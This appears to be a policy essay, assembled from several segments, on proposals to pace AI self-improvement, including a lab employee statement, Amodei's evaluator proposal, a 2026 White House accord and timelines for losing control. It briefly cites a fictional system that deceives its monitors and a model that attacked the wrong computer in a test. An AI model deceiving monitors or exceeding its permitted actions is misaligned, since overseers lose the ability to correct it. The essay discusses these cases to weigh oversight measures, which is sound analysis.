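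The signatories' request makes sense only if people can still use the tools after developing them. But the statement gives no date, and the signatories' comments in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* show that they don't agree on one. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Jason Wolfe notes that many experts think an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is plausible within two years. People with very different timelines can therefore support the same preparations, which helps when nobody can estimate the deadline well.

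They would find it harder to agree on when to use the tools. One signatory, Clark, thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 (*Import AI 455*, 2026). If governments started work in January 2027 and needed two years, the tools would be ready just after that date. They could still be useful if people kept control for another year or two.

Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, doubts that people would have those extra years. Zvi quotes him complaining that the statement plays down the danger and saying that human security measures will be futile once AI is seriously improving itself. If he is right, governments would have to finish and use the tools before AI research is fully automated. They would also have to act on a forecast, because the clearest evidence of danger would come too late.

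*Should we pace AI self-improvement* identifies three claims behind the statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. Someone could reject the first claim and still want the option, since preparing to slow down would involve much smaller sacrifices than slowing down. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* warns that "pacing" could mean many different policies, and that a slowdown could delay new medicines and economic growth. It also warns that a public backlash could lead to badly designed measures, such as broad bans on data centres. Preparing more precise tools might make such bans less likely.

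OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI helped shape its wording, and the signatories acknowledge that no company can risk slowing down alone. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer show that a company can stop some work for weeks. A year-long slowdown would be much harder without an agreement, so the date that matters for this proposal is the last day on which rival companies and governments could still make and enforce an agreement.

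In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that politics moves too slowly to keep up with AI. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Amodei followed this in September with "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow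 pace of AI development...* (2026).

This order suits someone who thinks the chance to act could end soon but doesn't know when. A company can admit evaluators within months, while an international agreement may take years. Evaluators could also shorten the delay before outsiders hear about a dangerous system. But they can't slow anything down unless someone has the power to act on their warnings, and Amodei's other two steps depend on rivals and governments that may not be ready in time.

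The White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains much less about pace. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight. The accord isn't legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor or testing method.

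None of these four commitments requires a company to slow down. They depend on people finding and fixing problems, so they assume companies will still be able to correct their systems after something goes wrong. That assumption is reasonable for a model that attacks the wrong computer during a test, but much less safe for a system like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which can deceive its monitors and is designing its own successor. An auditor might catch such a system early, but the accord doesn't specify what would happen next.

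The signatories also left open turning their commitments into law later, which assumes that a later law would still come in time. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Plan A, by contrast, requires the American and Chinese governments to reach a binding agreement before 2030.

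On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due at the beginning of February 2027. If superintelligence could exist within a year, as Christiano warned in November 2026, two or three months of that year would pass before the government finished its report.

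If the report led to a law limiting automated AI research, and Congress took two years to pass it, the law would pass in February 2029. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, the chance that this would be too late is about 29% if people lose control when transformative AI arrives, about 46% if they lose it two years before that, and about 1% if they lose it three years after.
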